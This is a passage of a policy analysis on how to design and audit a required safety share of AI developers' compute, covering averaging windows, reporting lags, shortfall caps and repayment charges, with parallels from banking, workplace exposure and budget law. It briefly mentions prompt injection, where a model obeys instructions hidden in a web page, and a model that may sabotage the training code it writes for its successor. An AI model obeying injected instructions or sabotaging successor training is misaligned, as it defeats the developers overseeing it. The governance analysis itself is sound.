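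Late work could do even better if old knowledge stops applying. Gan considers a case in which knowledge gained at the start loses half its protective value by the end. When safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, the safety ratio could rise over time in only one of the technologies Gan tests, the one in which knowledge fades and productivity also triples. Nobody has measured how quickly safety findings go out of date, and a change in how developers build models could suddenly make them obsolete.

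This uncertainty is not a good reason to delay setting a floor. Gan asks how much a regulator loses by choosing a constant share before knowing how safety research works. In ten of thirteen cases, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. The loss is larger in the other three, where safety research also improves capabilities. It reaches 5.9 points under the rule with the 11.5 percent service cap when customers can use all the compute that capability research no longer needs. These results compare constant shares only with each other, so they are not evidence against front-loading, which lowered the risk by almost 7 points more than the best constant share.

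### Which work can wait

Later work can best make up for earlier neglect when it repairs a known, measurable fault before the model can do harm. One such fault is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. Suppose a developer finishes a model in September, keeps it in a secure test environment and plans to release it in November. Work on this fault in October is probably worth at least as much as work in March, because the model exists by then, agents can search for a fix within days, and later training can't undo the fix. Chen and colleagues' agents closed 79 percent of the gap on this fault in a small model. The developer does need a good test for prompt injection by October, so it should design one earlier.

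General research into how models think and why they misbehave can make up only part of the lost time. If a team finds a better way to detect deception in December instead of March, every later model still benefits, but the developer has spent nine months training and using models without it. Gan's equations put the value of such late work at 45 to 80 percent, assuming most of the danger comes at the end. Late work would be worth less if the danger came earlier.

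Checks that must come before a model is used for something dangerous can't be made up later. Suppose the same developer finishes a model in March and has it write training code for a successor, which is finished in June. If the developer first tests the March model for sabotage in October, it may discover the problem, but by then the successor trained with that code will have been running for four months and may have started work on a model of its own. An annual window would count the October test in full, even though the developer would have to examine or rebuild everything the March model touched, which could take far more effort than the test itself.

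## Find the shortest period that can be worked and audited

If testing has to happen before a model writes code for its successor, waiting until December to add up safety work is too slow. This favors the shortest averaging period that developers can work with and auditors can check. Developers can probably manage a month. Auditing takes longer and has more effect on how soon anyone learns of a breach.

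### Long runs and broken chips

Developers use their chips unevenly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day stretch of one training run on about 16,000 chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips in just under two months. Clusters are much larger now, so these figures are only a rough guide to run lengths in 2026.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute a day and must give safety at least 20 percent. It normally gives 25 units, but a 54-day run takes 85 units a day and leaves 15 for safety. If the floor applies daily, the developer breaches it 54 days in a row. Over the year, though, safety gets 54 × 15 + 311 × 25 = 8,585 units out of 36,500, or 23.5 percent. Few people would call this neglect, because the safety team kept most of its chips during the run and got the rest back afterwards.

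A window has to be long enough for the normal days to make up for the run:

shortest window = run length × (normal share − share during the run) ÷ (normal share − floor)

Here that is 54 × 10 ÷ 5 = 108 days, so the developer would narrowly fail a quarterly test if the whole run fell inside one quarter. If the developer normally gave safety 30 percent, 81 days would be enough.

This argument for a window of at least three months assumes that the run needs all 85 units. On 80 units, the developer would meet the floor every day, and the run would take about 57 days instead of 54 if its speed is proportional to its number of chips. Moving chips in the middle of a run is more disruptive than this small delay, because engineers have to save the job, rearrange the network and restart the job. A developer that knows the rule in advance can avoid this by setting chips aside before the run starts.

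Large runs may also matter less than the example suggests. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can postpone a small experiment more easily than it can shrink a run already under way, so it can usually do something to protect its safety share.

Hardware failures are harder to plan for. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in those 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. If a fault stops the safety team's cluster, the safety share drops that day without anyone deciding to cut it. The table gives the share a developer would need on normal days to meet a 20 percent floor after losing a day or a week of safety work. It assumes the rule counts available compute, so the total stays the same.

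| Averaging window | Share needed after losing one day | Share needed after losing one week |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Impossible | Impossible |
| One week | 23.3% | Impossible |
| Two weeks | 21.5% | 40% |
| 30 days | 20.7% | 26.1% |
| One quarter | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| One year | 20.1% | 20.4% |

With a 30-day window, a developer that aims for 21 percent can lose a day, and one that aims for 26 percent can lose almost a week. With a two-week window, a developer that loses one week would have to double its safety share in the other. The shortest averaging window that leaves reasonable room for accidents therefore seems to be about a month.

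Safety testing is uneven in the other direction, because much of it happens shortly before a release. A developer might use 40 percent of its research compute for safety in the two weeks before a launch. Under a two-week window, that surplus doesn't count toward later periods, so the developer has a reason to spread its tests out even when the model isn't ready for them.

Some safety work runs steadily every day. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure for a company that isn't slowing down, 4 percent of compute goes to safeguard classifiers, the models that check customers' requests for misuse, and another 4 percent goes to research that doesn't advance capabilities. If a rule counted the classifiers as safety effort, the company would do half of its safety work every day without any planning. But classifiers do more work when there are more customers, so the company could then meet part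 of a research requirement by selling more of its product.

### One week in July

Anthropic's published safety share shows what a developer can measure today. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of compute from July 13 to 20, published in an analysis on September 17, relies on a narrow definition of safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the analysis, the estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6 percent figure doesn't measure safety's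 share of effort.

News reports disagree about what the analysis's 12 percent figure measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's 6 percent share of the company's research overall. Both outlets report the 6 percent figure the same way.

One week of data shows that Anthropic can sort its compute into these categories, and roughly how far it was from a given floor. It would have had to more than triple its safety work that week to reach 20 percent of research compute under the same definition.

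The week doesn't reveal much about the year. If safety received 3 percent in three weeks out of four and 15 percent in the fourth, the average would be 6 percent, but no single week would show it. A company that chooses its own week can also choose a flattering one. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and 6 percent is not an impressive figure. Anthropic calls the figures a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

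The delay before publication also matters. The analysis came out 59 days after the measured week ended, a delay about eight times as long as the period it covered. That is understandable for a first attempt, and IT之家 notes that Anthropic still regards the measurements as prototypes. A developer subject to a monthly rule would have to publish much faster.

### Logging every job

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. These disclosures, or VCAD, would replace occasional snapshots with a continuous record. Dean and Larsen set out the procedure in four steps.

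The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log includes the person responsible, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time, and the code and datasets. It also links the job to any AI agent that started it and any jobs it started. Because each entry has a time, an auditor could calculate the safety share for any day, month or year from the log. A regulator could therefore shorten the averaging window later without asking companies to build a new system.

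Second, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts jobs using both AI and human judgment. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks it hasn't switched on. In the example disclosure, idle compute is 7 percent of the total, almost twice the share of research that doesn't advance capabilities.

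Third, the company publishes the results. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report on each two-week period, including an estimate of the report's error rate. The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen would first include the report in the safety framework that California requires, and later move it to a channel with more serious legal liability, such as the company's financial disclosures.

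The random sample could be quite effective at catching mislabeled projects. If 10 percent of the compute labeled as safety is really capability work, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects is mislabeled is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only 2 percent is mislabeled, one report has a 45 percent chance of including a mislabeled project, but six reports, about a quarter's worth, have a 97 percent chance. This assumes that a reader can recognize the problem from a project's description, which a careful cheat would try to prevent.

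Fourth, an auditor verifies the report. Lifland says the auditor has to check both that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. The second check has to cover more than the company's own buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers mainly use chips they rent from cloud companies. An auditor would need those companies' records too, because otherwise a developer could report a perfect safety share for its main cluster and train its next model elsewhere.

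### When the error is larger than the shortfall

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could hold up against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at around 6 percent even in that case.

How much the 6 percent error matters for a safety floor depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, a reported safety share of 20 percent could really be 18.8 percent, which is tolerable. If it is 6 percentage points of all compute, the true share could be 14 percent, and a developer that did no safety research could report that it met a 5 percent floor, which is where the AI Futures Project would start.

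A drafter should plan for the larger error. A cheating developer would hide capability work or label it as something else, and it does far more capability work than safety work. In Dean and Larsen's example, moving 6 of the 64 points of capability research into the safety category would shift less than a tenth of that research but more than double the apparent safety share.

With an error of 6 points and a floor of 20 percent, whether an auditor can find a shortfall depends on its size. A developer that gives safety 5 percent is 15 points short, and a single two-week report should expose it. A developer that gives 18 percent could stay 2 points short indefinitely without being caught. Over a year, it would withhold from safety about a week's worth of its total compute, which is probably acceptable if the rule catches large breaches quickly.

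A longer window averages out random mistakes, but not deliberate cheating, which is what Dean and Larsen's estimate is about. If each of 26 two-week reports were off by 6 points in a random direction, the yearly average would typically be off by only 6 ÷ √26, or 1.2 points. But if a developer disguises the same amount of training work in every report, each report is off by 6 points in the same direction, and so is the yearly average. In that case, a longer window delays the result without making it more accurate.

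### From shortfall to confirmation

After an averaging window closes, two more periods pass before anyone outside can confirm a breach. The reporting period, as used here, is the time the company takes to publish its figures. The audit period is the time an outsider takes to confirm them. For a shortfall that begins on the first day of a window, the wait is therefore:

detection lag = averaging period + reporting period + audit period

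An annual rule with two months to report and three to audit has a detection lag of 17 months. Auditors might not find a shortfall that began on January 1, 2027 until the end of May 2028.

Recent practice suggests how long reporting and auditing take. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to July 15, about a month before publication, and that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The best example of an audit is METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team took 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was answering a harder question than how many chip-hours went to safety, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and was not trying to prove or rule out cheating.

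The next table uses those figures for the quarterly schedule and one of the two-week schedules. The other two-week schedule assumes that auditors work inside the company all year and can check a report in two weeks, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. The last column converts the lag into the time the same progress would have taken before the recent speedup, using a progress multiplier of 2, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic.

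| Schedule | Averaging | Reporting | Audit | Detection lag | Old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 12 months | 2 months | 3 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 1 month | 11 weeks | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Two-week, visiting auditors | 2 weeks | 1 week | 11 weeks | 14 weeks | 6.4 months |
| Two-week, resident auditors | 2 weeks | 1 week | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 2.3 months |

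Shortening the window is of limited use if the audit stays slow. Under the two-week schedule with visiting auditors, the audit takes 11 of the 14 weeks. Moving the auditors into the company saves nine weeks, more than shortening a two-month window to one day would save.

The reporting interval also doesn't have to match the averaging window. Suppose the floor of 20 percent applies to each quarter and the developer reports every two weeks to resident auditors. If it can switch at most half its compute to safety, it needs about 36 days at that level to meet the floor, so it can no longer pass after 55 days without safety work. The fourth report runs through day 56, and the auditors can confirm it by the end of week 11, two weeks before the quarter ends. The developer keeps the flexibility of a quarterly average, which it may need for a long training run, and the outside world still learns of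 a complete stop before the quarter is over.

At much higher speeds, no schedule in the table is good enough. A tolerance of six months of old-pace progress requires a window of about five weeks at a multiplier of 8 and six days at 50. A developer could manage a five-week window but could hardly work with a six-day one. At a multiplier of 50, even auditors on the fastest schedule would confirm a breach only after almost five years' worth of progress.

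All these figures depend on the company's own records being right. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, mentions that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. An honest company can miss a safety problem for most of a year, and its regular reports won't help outsiders find a problem it doesn't know about.

### What rivals need to know

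A long detection lag is especially damaging when several developers agree to hold back. Each gives up some progress on the understanding that the others will do the same. If one secretly sprints, the rest need to find out while they can still respond.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability research gets 66 percent of compute normally and 20 percent under an agreement. A developer that secretly returns to 66 percent has 3.3 times the research compute of a compliant rival of the same size. If progress increases with the square root of research compute, which is a common kind of assumption, the violator advances about 1.8 times as fast. Its lead grows by roughly 0.8 months for every month the violation goes unnoticed. By the time the violation was confirmed, the developer would be 14 months ahead under the annual schedule, five months ahead under the quarterly one, and four weeks ahead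 with two-week reports and resident auditors.

The honest developer might abandon the agreement just because it thinks its rival could be cheating and that it would find out too late. Few chief executives would stake their company on the verified figures available under the annual schedule, which are five months old when an audit comes out and 17 months old just before the next one.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that reallocating compute with a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If so, confirming the first breach under an annual schedule would take longer than the entire expected delay.

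One objection to frequent reports is that rivals can learn from them. Published two-week figures would show when a company started a large training run and perhaps how large it was. Companies take this risk seriously. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Lifland offers a way around this by treating publication as desirable but verification as essential. A company could give its auditors the full figures every two weeks, while the public and its competitors learn only whether it met the floor. Competitors would then have to trust the auditors, so it would help to give competitors a say in choosing them.

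### Tidying up for the reporting date

Any rule that measures compliance on only some days gives companies a reason to behave well only on those days. Banks provide the clearest evidence. Regulators limit how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, and in some countries they long calculated this ratio from the balance sheet on the last day of each quarter. Munyan (2015), in a working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that non-US banks cut their borrowing in one large American market for short-term loans by an average of $170 billion at every quarter-end, about a tenth of the market. This practice is called window dressing, because the banks borrowed the money again after the reporting date.

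Averaging the ratio over every day of the quarter removes most of the reason for window dressing. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded to the practice by requiring banks to disclose daily averages for this kind of lending alongside their quarter-end figures. American regulators already used daily averages for their banks' balance sheets.

A true averaging window includes every day, so a developer can't inflate the result much with one good day. Sampling only part of the period makes inflation easier. Suppose a regulator found full accounts too much trouble and asked only for the last week of each quarter, in the style of Anthropic's July estimate. A developer could give safety 5 percent for 12 weeks and 20 percent in the thirteenth, then report 20 percent every quarter when its real average was 6.2 percent.

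If companies log all their jobs, daily averages require hardly any extra work. If they don't, the auditor can pick a week at random after the quarter ends. The developer with one good week in thirteen would then have a 92 percent chance of being caught each quarter. Random selection only works if nobody can rewrite old records, so the company would have to give the auditor copies of its records as it makes them.

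Labels need the same protection, because a developer that is slightly below the floor near the end of a window will be tempted to relabel some of its borderline projects as safety research. This would be much easier to spot if developers had to label each job when it starts and explain every later change.

### Schedules that already exist

Regulators could build on an existing reporting schedule. California's summaries of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their own models already give large developers a reporting date every three months, unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries need not include a safety share, so regulators would have to add that requirement. OpenAI also reassessed its compute budgets quarterly, so a quarterly safety share would match how often at least one company made these decisions.

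The auditing commitments of late 2026 have the same limitation. The independent audits under the White House accord have no safety share to check. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed would suit a short window better, because they could check a two-week report much faster than a visiting team could. But they could only confirm the company's share, with no floor to compare it to.

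## Set short-period minimums and repayment terms

If the only floor is an annual average, a developer that stops its safety work in January hasn't broken any rule yet and may be able to wait until August to restart, even if frequent reports show outsiders that it stopped. A drafter can prevent this and still keep the annual average, which developers need for long training runs and bursts of testing. For example, the drafter can add a short-period minimum, which is a lower floor that applies to every week or month inside the longer window, or cap the shortfall.

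### A 20 percent year with a 10 percent month

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute every month, can switch at most half of it to safety, and must reach 20 percent over a calendar year. With no other condition, it can go 7.2 months without safety work. If the rule adds a monthly minimum of 10 percent, the developer can give safety 10 units for t months, then 50 units for the rest of the year:

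10 × t + 50 × (12 − t) = 240

This gives t = 9. The worst schedule that the rule allows is therefore nine months at 10 percent and three at 50. For a window W, a floor f, a maximum safety share m and a monthly minimum b, the general formula is:

longest stretch at the minimum = W × (m − f) ÷ (m − b)

The lean period is longer than the 7.2-month gap it replaces, but the shortfall peaks at 90 units instead of 144. A monthly minimum of 15 percent would lower the peak to about 51 units, although the developer could then stay at the minimum for more than ten months.

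Complete pauses are still possible, because a developer can meet the requirement for a 30-day month with six days at 50 percent safety effort. If it does this work on the first six days of one month and the last six days of the next, it goes 48 days without safety work. At a progress multiplier of 8, about a year of progress at the old pace would happen in those 48 days. A weekly minimum of 10 percent would cut the longest pause to about 11 days, but a hardware failure that stopped safety work for a week would put the developer in breach.

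Calendar years cause the same problem here as with complete gaps. A developer can do each year's three heavy months at the start of one year and the end of the next, with 18 months at 10 percent in between. A rolling year limits the period at 10 percent to nine months if compute is flat, and to about seven if compute doubles every six months and the rule uses a ratio of totals.

Setting the monthly minimum at half the floor leaves fair room for accidents. A developer that normally gives safety 20 percent of compute could lose its safety cluster for 15 days and still meet the 10 percent minimum for the month. With a minimum of 15 percent, it could lose the cluster for only about a week. The 54-day training run that left safety 15 percent of compute would meet either minimum.

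### Capping the debt

A monthly minimum lets small deficits add up, and a shortfall cap limits the total. Suppose the cap is 30 units, or one and a half months of required safety work. A developer that starts with nothing owed would reach the cap after 45 days without safety work, or after three months at 10 percent, which is half the required level.

However, a cap on debt does little if the developer can save unlimited surplus work. The developer could give safety 50 percent for the first 3.8 months and build up a surplus of 114 units. It could then do no safety work for 7.2 months, which would use up the surplus and leave it owing 30 units, and repay those in the last month. The gap is as long as it would be without a cap, and it comes late in the year, which is the worst time if progress is accelerating.

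The drafter therefore has to limit savings as well. The table shows the worst cases within one calendar year, assuming flat compute and a maximum safety share of 50 percent. The last two columns also assume that the developer spreads its work evenly within each month.

| Added to the 20% annual floor | Longest time with no safety work | Longest time at 10% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 months | 9 months | 144 units |
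| Monthly minimum of 10% | 48 days | 9 months | 90 units |
| Shortfall cap of 30 units, unlimited savings | 7.2 months | 9 months | 30 units |
| Shortfall cap and savings cap of 30 units each | 3 months | 6 months | 30 units |
| Monthly minimum and both caps | 48 days | 6 months | 30 units |

With both caps, the annual average matters much less. The developer's balance can fall by at most 60 units, from 30 saved to 30 owed, so safety gets at least 180 of the 1,200 units, or 15 percent, in any twelve months. A growing company needs caps that grow with it, so the drafter should set them at 30 percent of the current month's compute instead of a fixed number of chip-hours.

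### Laws that already combine long and short periods

Limits on workplace chemicals combine several periods in one rule. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Airborne Contaminants* sets an average for the eight-hour workday, a 15-minute average that applies even when the day's average is low enough, and, for some substances, a ceiling that exposure may never exceed. For acetone, a common solvent, the three limits are 500, 750 and 3,000 parts per million. If only the eight-hour average applied, a worker could legally breathe the whole day's allowance in 15 minutes, at 16,000 parts per million.

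The federal benzene rule has the same structure, with limits of 1 part per million over eight hours and 5 parts per million over any 15 minutes. eCFR's *Benzene* requires employers to take the 15-minute samples where they have reason to expect high exposure, such as where workers open tanks. An auditor of safety effort could similarly start with the weeks of a large training run.

Some federal limits on workplace exposure include repayment terms. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) allows brief peaks above the ceiling for certain substances, but the worker's exposure during the rest of the shift must be low enough to keep the shift's average within the limit. In the regulation's example, a substance has an average limit of 10 parts per million, a ceiling of 25 and a permitted peak of 50 for at most ten minutes. A worker exposed to 50 for ten minutes could average at most about 9.1 over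 the other 470 minutes.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and a federal appeals court once disagreed about the reasons for these short periods. OSHA's *Ethylene Oxide* (1985) rejected a short-term limit for that gas as unsupported by the health evidence. OSHA took the same position on asbestos in 1986 because it had no evidence that a burst of exposure did more harm than the same dose spread over eight hours. The court then ruled that this was the wrong test, and that OSHA had to set a short-term limit if the limit would further reduce a significant risk and employers could feasibly comply.

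OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos, Tremolite, Anthophyllite, and Actinolite* (1988) applied the court's test and added a limit of 1 fiber per cubic centimeter of air over 30 minutes. The eight-hour limit was 0.2. A worker exposed at the new limit for half an hour a day, and not otherwise exposed, would average about 0.06 over the shift. OSHA calculated that this worker's cancer risk would be 67 percent lower than at the eight-hour limit. It chose 1 fiber over 30 minutes because that was the lowest level employers could both measure and achieve mainly through better equipment and work practices.

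OSHA's argument doesn't apply to a safety floor. Limiting short bursts of asbestos exposure reduces the total dose because nobody tries to use up the rest of the allowance. But a developer that must do more safety work in March can do less in October and still finish the year at exactly 20 percent. A monthly minimum therefore changes when the work is done but may not increase the total. To justify one, a drafter has to argue that neglect does more harm when it is concentrated than when the same amount is spread out. OSHA could not support that claim for asbestos. The evidence is better for safety research, since some checks are useful only before a developer relies on a model.

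Radiation limits use much longer periods. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* reports that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends limiting workers to an average of 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2020) likewise sets limits of 50 in one year and 100 in five. Under these limits, a worker could receive the full five-year dose in as little as two years, but then none in the other three. Five years is a reasonable period because long-term cancer risk depends largely on the accumulated dose, while the annual cap prevents a worker from receiving the full five-year dose in a single year.

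The Council of the European Union later restricted five-year averaging to special circumstances in *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013). The directive's article on *Dose limits for occupational exposure* limits doses to 20 millisieverts in any single year. National authorities may approve up to 50 in particular cases, as long as the annual average over any five consecutive years does not exceed 20. Drafters of a safety floor could similarly apply it to a short period and require developers to request permission to use a longer one, for example before a large training run.

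California's carbon market has let companies settle most of their emissions at the end of a period of about three years. But each year they have had to hand over allowances, which are permits to emit one metric ton each, for 30 percent of the previous year's emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whenever a company emits it, so the long period does little extra harm to the climate. The yearly deadline mainly keeps companies from owing more allowances than they can obtain. A monthly safety minimum set at the same proportion of a 20 percent floor would be only 6 percent. Safety research needs a higher minimum because its value depends on when it is done.

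The closest legal parallel to a safety floor is the medical loss ratio in the US Affordable Care Act of 2010. Health insurers must spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and improvements in its quality, or 85 percent for large employers' plans. The ratio is calculated each year from three years of combined data, so it is a ratio of totals over a rolling window. Averaging over three years keeps one unusual year of medical claims from deciding the result.

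The medical loss ratio has no annual minimum. An insurer with equal premiums each year could spend 70 percent of them on care in one year and 85 percent in each of the other two, and still average 80 percent. If its three-year average falls below the required minimum, it rebates the difference to its customers. This works for insurance because it returns money to customers who paid too much, but an AI developer's payment in December can't replace a test that a model needed in March.

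### What should an hour of late work cost?

Growing compute makes it cheap to repay missed safety work hour for hour. If a developer uses 100 units in month 1 and its compute doubles every six months, then:

compute in month n = 100 × 2^((n − 1)/6)

In month 12 that comes to about 356 units, so repaying the 20 units owed for month 1 takes 5.6 percent of the month's compute (20 ÷ 356) instead of 20 percent.

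A charge on late effort can cancel this advantage. If the debt grows at the same rate as compute, it is multiplied by 2^(1/6) each month, an increase of about 12.2 percent. After 11 months, a debt of 20 units has grown to about 71, which is 20 percent of the compute in month 12. The developer gives up the same share of its chips whether it does the work on time or late. For a company whose compute triples in a year, the charge would be about 9.6 percent a month.

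With this charge, the requirement applies to the mean of monthly shares instead of the ratio of totals. Existing debt grows at the same rate as compute, so debt as a fraction of the current month's compute changes only by the gap between the floor and that month's safety share. If surplus work is adjusted the same way, the balance at the end of the year is zero exactly when the monthly shares average 20 percent. A developer that had done no safety work for nine months would have to give safety 80 percent of its compute in the last three, compared with 51 percent without the charge.

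The charge should be based on growth in the developer's own compute, not an industry average. Suppose a company owes 20 units in September and opens a data center in October that raises its monthly compute from 100 units to 400. An industry rate of 12.2 percent would raise the debt to about 22 units, less than 6 percent of October's compute. A charge based on the company's own growth would raise it to 80 units, or 20 percent. However, the charge should never reduce the debt, because a developer could then wait for a month of low compute use and repay less.

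Raising repayment in line with compute growth only makes late work as large a burden on the developer's chips as work done on time. It doesn't remove the advantage of reaching a stronger model sooner or account for how much less late research may achieve. By Gan's equations, late catch-up was worth 45 to 80 percent as much as steady work. If benefits rose in proportion to effort, the developer would have to do between 1.25 and 2.2 hours of late work for every hour it missed. Matching compute growth would require about 2.8 hours after nine months, which exceeds that range, though diminishing returns make the margin smaller than these figures suggest. No amount of late work helps if the missed work was a check that had to come before the model was used.

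The rule needs separate terms for surplus safety work that a developer saves for later. If savings grow with compute, a developer that does 20 extra units in January can skip 71 units in December, which rewards working early and then sprinting. If savings don't grow, the developer can skip only 20 units, or 5.6 percent of December's compute. That would discourage sprints, but also the early research that is most valuable in Gan's model. A reasonable compromise is to let savings grow with compute but expire after three months. A developer could then save up for a training run, but couldn't use research from spring to make up for neglect in autumn.

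The repayment deadline can be short as well. Suppose each month's shortfall is due within three months, oldest first, and compute is flat. A developer that gives safety 10 percent from January to March owes 30 units and must repay 10 by the end of each month from April to June. Giving safety 30 percent in each of those months would be enough. If compute is growing, the charge would increase these amounts. A single deadline in December would be simpler, but it would encourage developers to leave the work until then.

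### What happens before a deadline

Most discretionary funding for US federal agencies expires if it isn't committed by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) covers 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of that spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

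A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every September 30 at 9 p.m., just after the fiscal year ended in the East, someone called to ask whether the office could use some money in its remaining three hours. The data are consistent with this account. On the last day of the fiscal year, spending on contracts below $100,000 was 75 percent higher in the Pacific time zone, with no such effect for larger contracts or on the other days of that week.

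To test whether the rush also lowered quality, Liebman and Mahoney looked at 686 major information technology projects with a combined $130 billion in planned spending. Each project had a rating from 0 to 10 on a government website, based on its costs, its schedule and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which other factors they controlled for, and scored about one point lower on average.

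Some very large projects made the difference look bigger. Projects in the two lowest of five rating groups received 48.7 percent of last-week spending, compared with 8.6 percent of spending in the rest of the year. When each project counts equally, the figures are 10.6 and 5.7 percent. The drop came from the officers' evaluations, since the cost and schedule ratings showed no significant difference. Officers with shorter and longer tenures at their agencies gave similar results, which suggests they weren't simply distrusting projects they remembered from the rush. The effect also remained when comparing projects from the same contracting office, so it probably isn't just that bad planners leave things late.

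Liebman and Mahoney suggest two explanations. Agencies may hold money back for emergencies and then spend what is left on projects they care less about, or the rush may leave managers less time for each contract. Competitive contracts were somewhat more likely to attract only one bid in the last week of the year, which suggests time pressure, but Liebman and Mahoney couldn't tell from the data how much each explanation mattered. Their 2017 version reports the same jump in spending and "substantially lower quality ratings" for technology projects started at the end of the year.

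Rushed safety research could suffer in the same way. Federal agencies rush to spend money they are about to lose, while a developer in December will keep its chips and would rather use them for something else. But the developer has at least as strong a reason to choose bad projects. If the rule counts chip-hours, a huge experiment that nobody needs counts as much as a careful one and takes far fewer people to run. A developer that goes from spending 5 percent of its compute on safety to 65 percent for three months increases its safety work thirteenfold, for much longer than the agencies' one-week rush. With a 10 percent monthly minimum, the increase would be at most fivefold if the developer can switch only half its compute.

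AI agents might still do good work in a rush when they are fixing known faults and the results can be clearly scored. Work that depends on experienced reviewers would be more likely to suffer. Nobody has measured how rushing affects the quality of work at AI developers, so the federal study is better evidence that a deadline will cause a rush than that the research will be bad.

A more flexible deadline seems to help. The Justice Department may keep unspent technology money for the following year, and Liebman and Mahoney found no year-end spike in its technology spending and no drop in quality. They caution that the quality result is based on one agency and a small number of contracts. In their model, letting agencies carry money over indefinitely raised the value of spending by up to 13 percent, and a three-month grace period produced almost three quarters of that gain.

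Carrying money over postpones work, so the equivalent for an AI developer is a little extra time to repay a shortfall, with the usual charge. A rolling window also helps, because the whole year's shortfall never falls due on a single date. Monthly deadlines for small shortfalls would probably cause smaller rushes than one annual deadline for a large one, but they would give a company twelve chances a year to inflate its reported effort.

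### When the capability comes before the repayment

All these terms depend on the developer still caring about the rule when the debt falls due. Suppose a developer under an annual floor stops safety work on January 1, and in June it builds a system that can do nearly all of the developer's research. At that point it owes five months of safety work but has not violated the annual requirement. By December it may be so far ahead that a penalty no longer matters to it, or the system may already have caused damage that later research can't undo.

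Fines are the easiest penalty to write into law, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low. Anthropic was spending about $3.3 billion a month on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a 20 percent floor on all compute would come to roughly $670 million a month. A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of that.

A larger fine would deter ordinary delay. California's carbon market has charged companies four allowances for every one they failed to hand over on time, and a regulator could similarly charge a multiple of the missing safety compute. It could collect the fine in chip-hours and give them to outside safety researchers, much as the AI Futures Project would let companies donate compute. But a company might willingly accept a fine that arrives after a decisive breakthrough. If skipping safety work raised its chance of a trillion-dollar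 lead by one percentage point (an invented figure), the expected gain would be $10 billion, and the company might consider a $5 billion fine worth paying.

A halt would stop capability work until the developer had cleared its debt. Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* have a similar rule for individual workers. An employer that learns a worker may have exceeded a dose limit must take that worker off any job likely to add to the dose. The employer must also investigate and report to the regulator within 21 days, and the regulator can attach conditions to the worker's return.

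A halt takes effect before the end of the year and frees chips for the overdue work. With a shortfall cap of 30 units, a developer that does no safety work from January 1 passes the cap in mid-February. With reports every two weeks and auditors inside the company, outsiders could confirm this by mid-March, so a halt could begin well before June. But at a progress multiplier of 8, the eleven weeks from January 1 to mid-March would already have brought as much progress as about 20 months at the old pace.

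The main objection to a halt is that it is a severe response to what may be a mistake. An accounting error of 6 percentage points could put an honest company over the cap within five months, and stopping its research would seriously harm it. A regulator might hesitate to impose such a penalty, and developers would learn to expect that hesitation. A halt also creates the strongest time pressure, because capability research can't restart until safety work clears the debt. The company would be tempted to run whatever safety work used the most chips, so auditors would have to review the work itself before letting capability research resume. The halt would also have to cover research done by existing models, not just new training runs.

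If borrowing is banned, there is no debt to collect. The developer could give safety less than 20 percent only after saving enough surplus to cover the difference. In the earlier example, a 54-day training run left safety 5 points below the floor. A developer that normally gives safety 25 percent, 5 points above the floor, would have to save for 54 days before the run. If its compute was growing and its savings weren't, it would have to save for longer.

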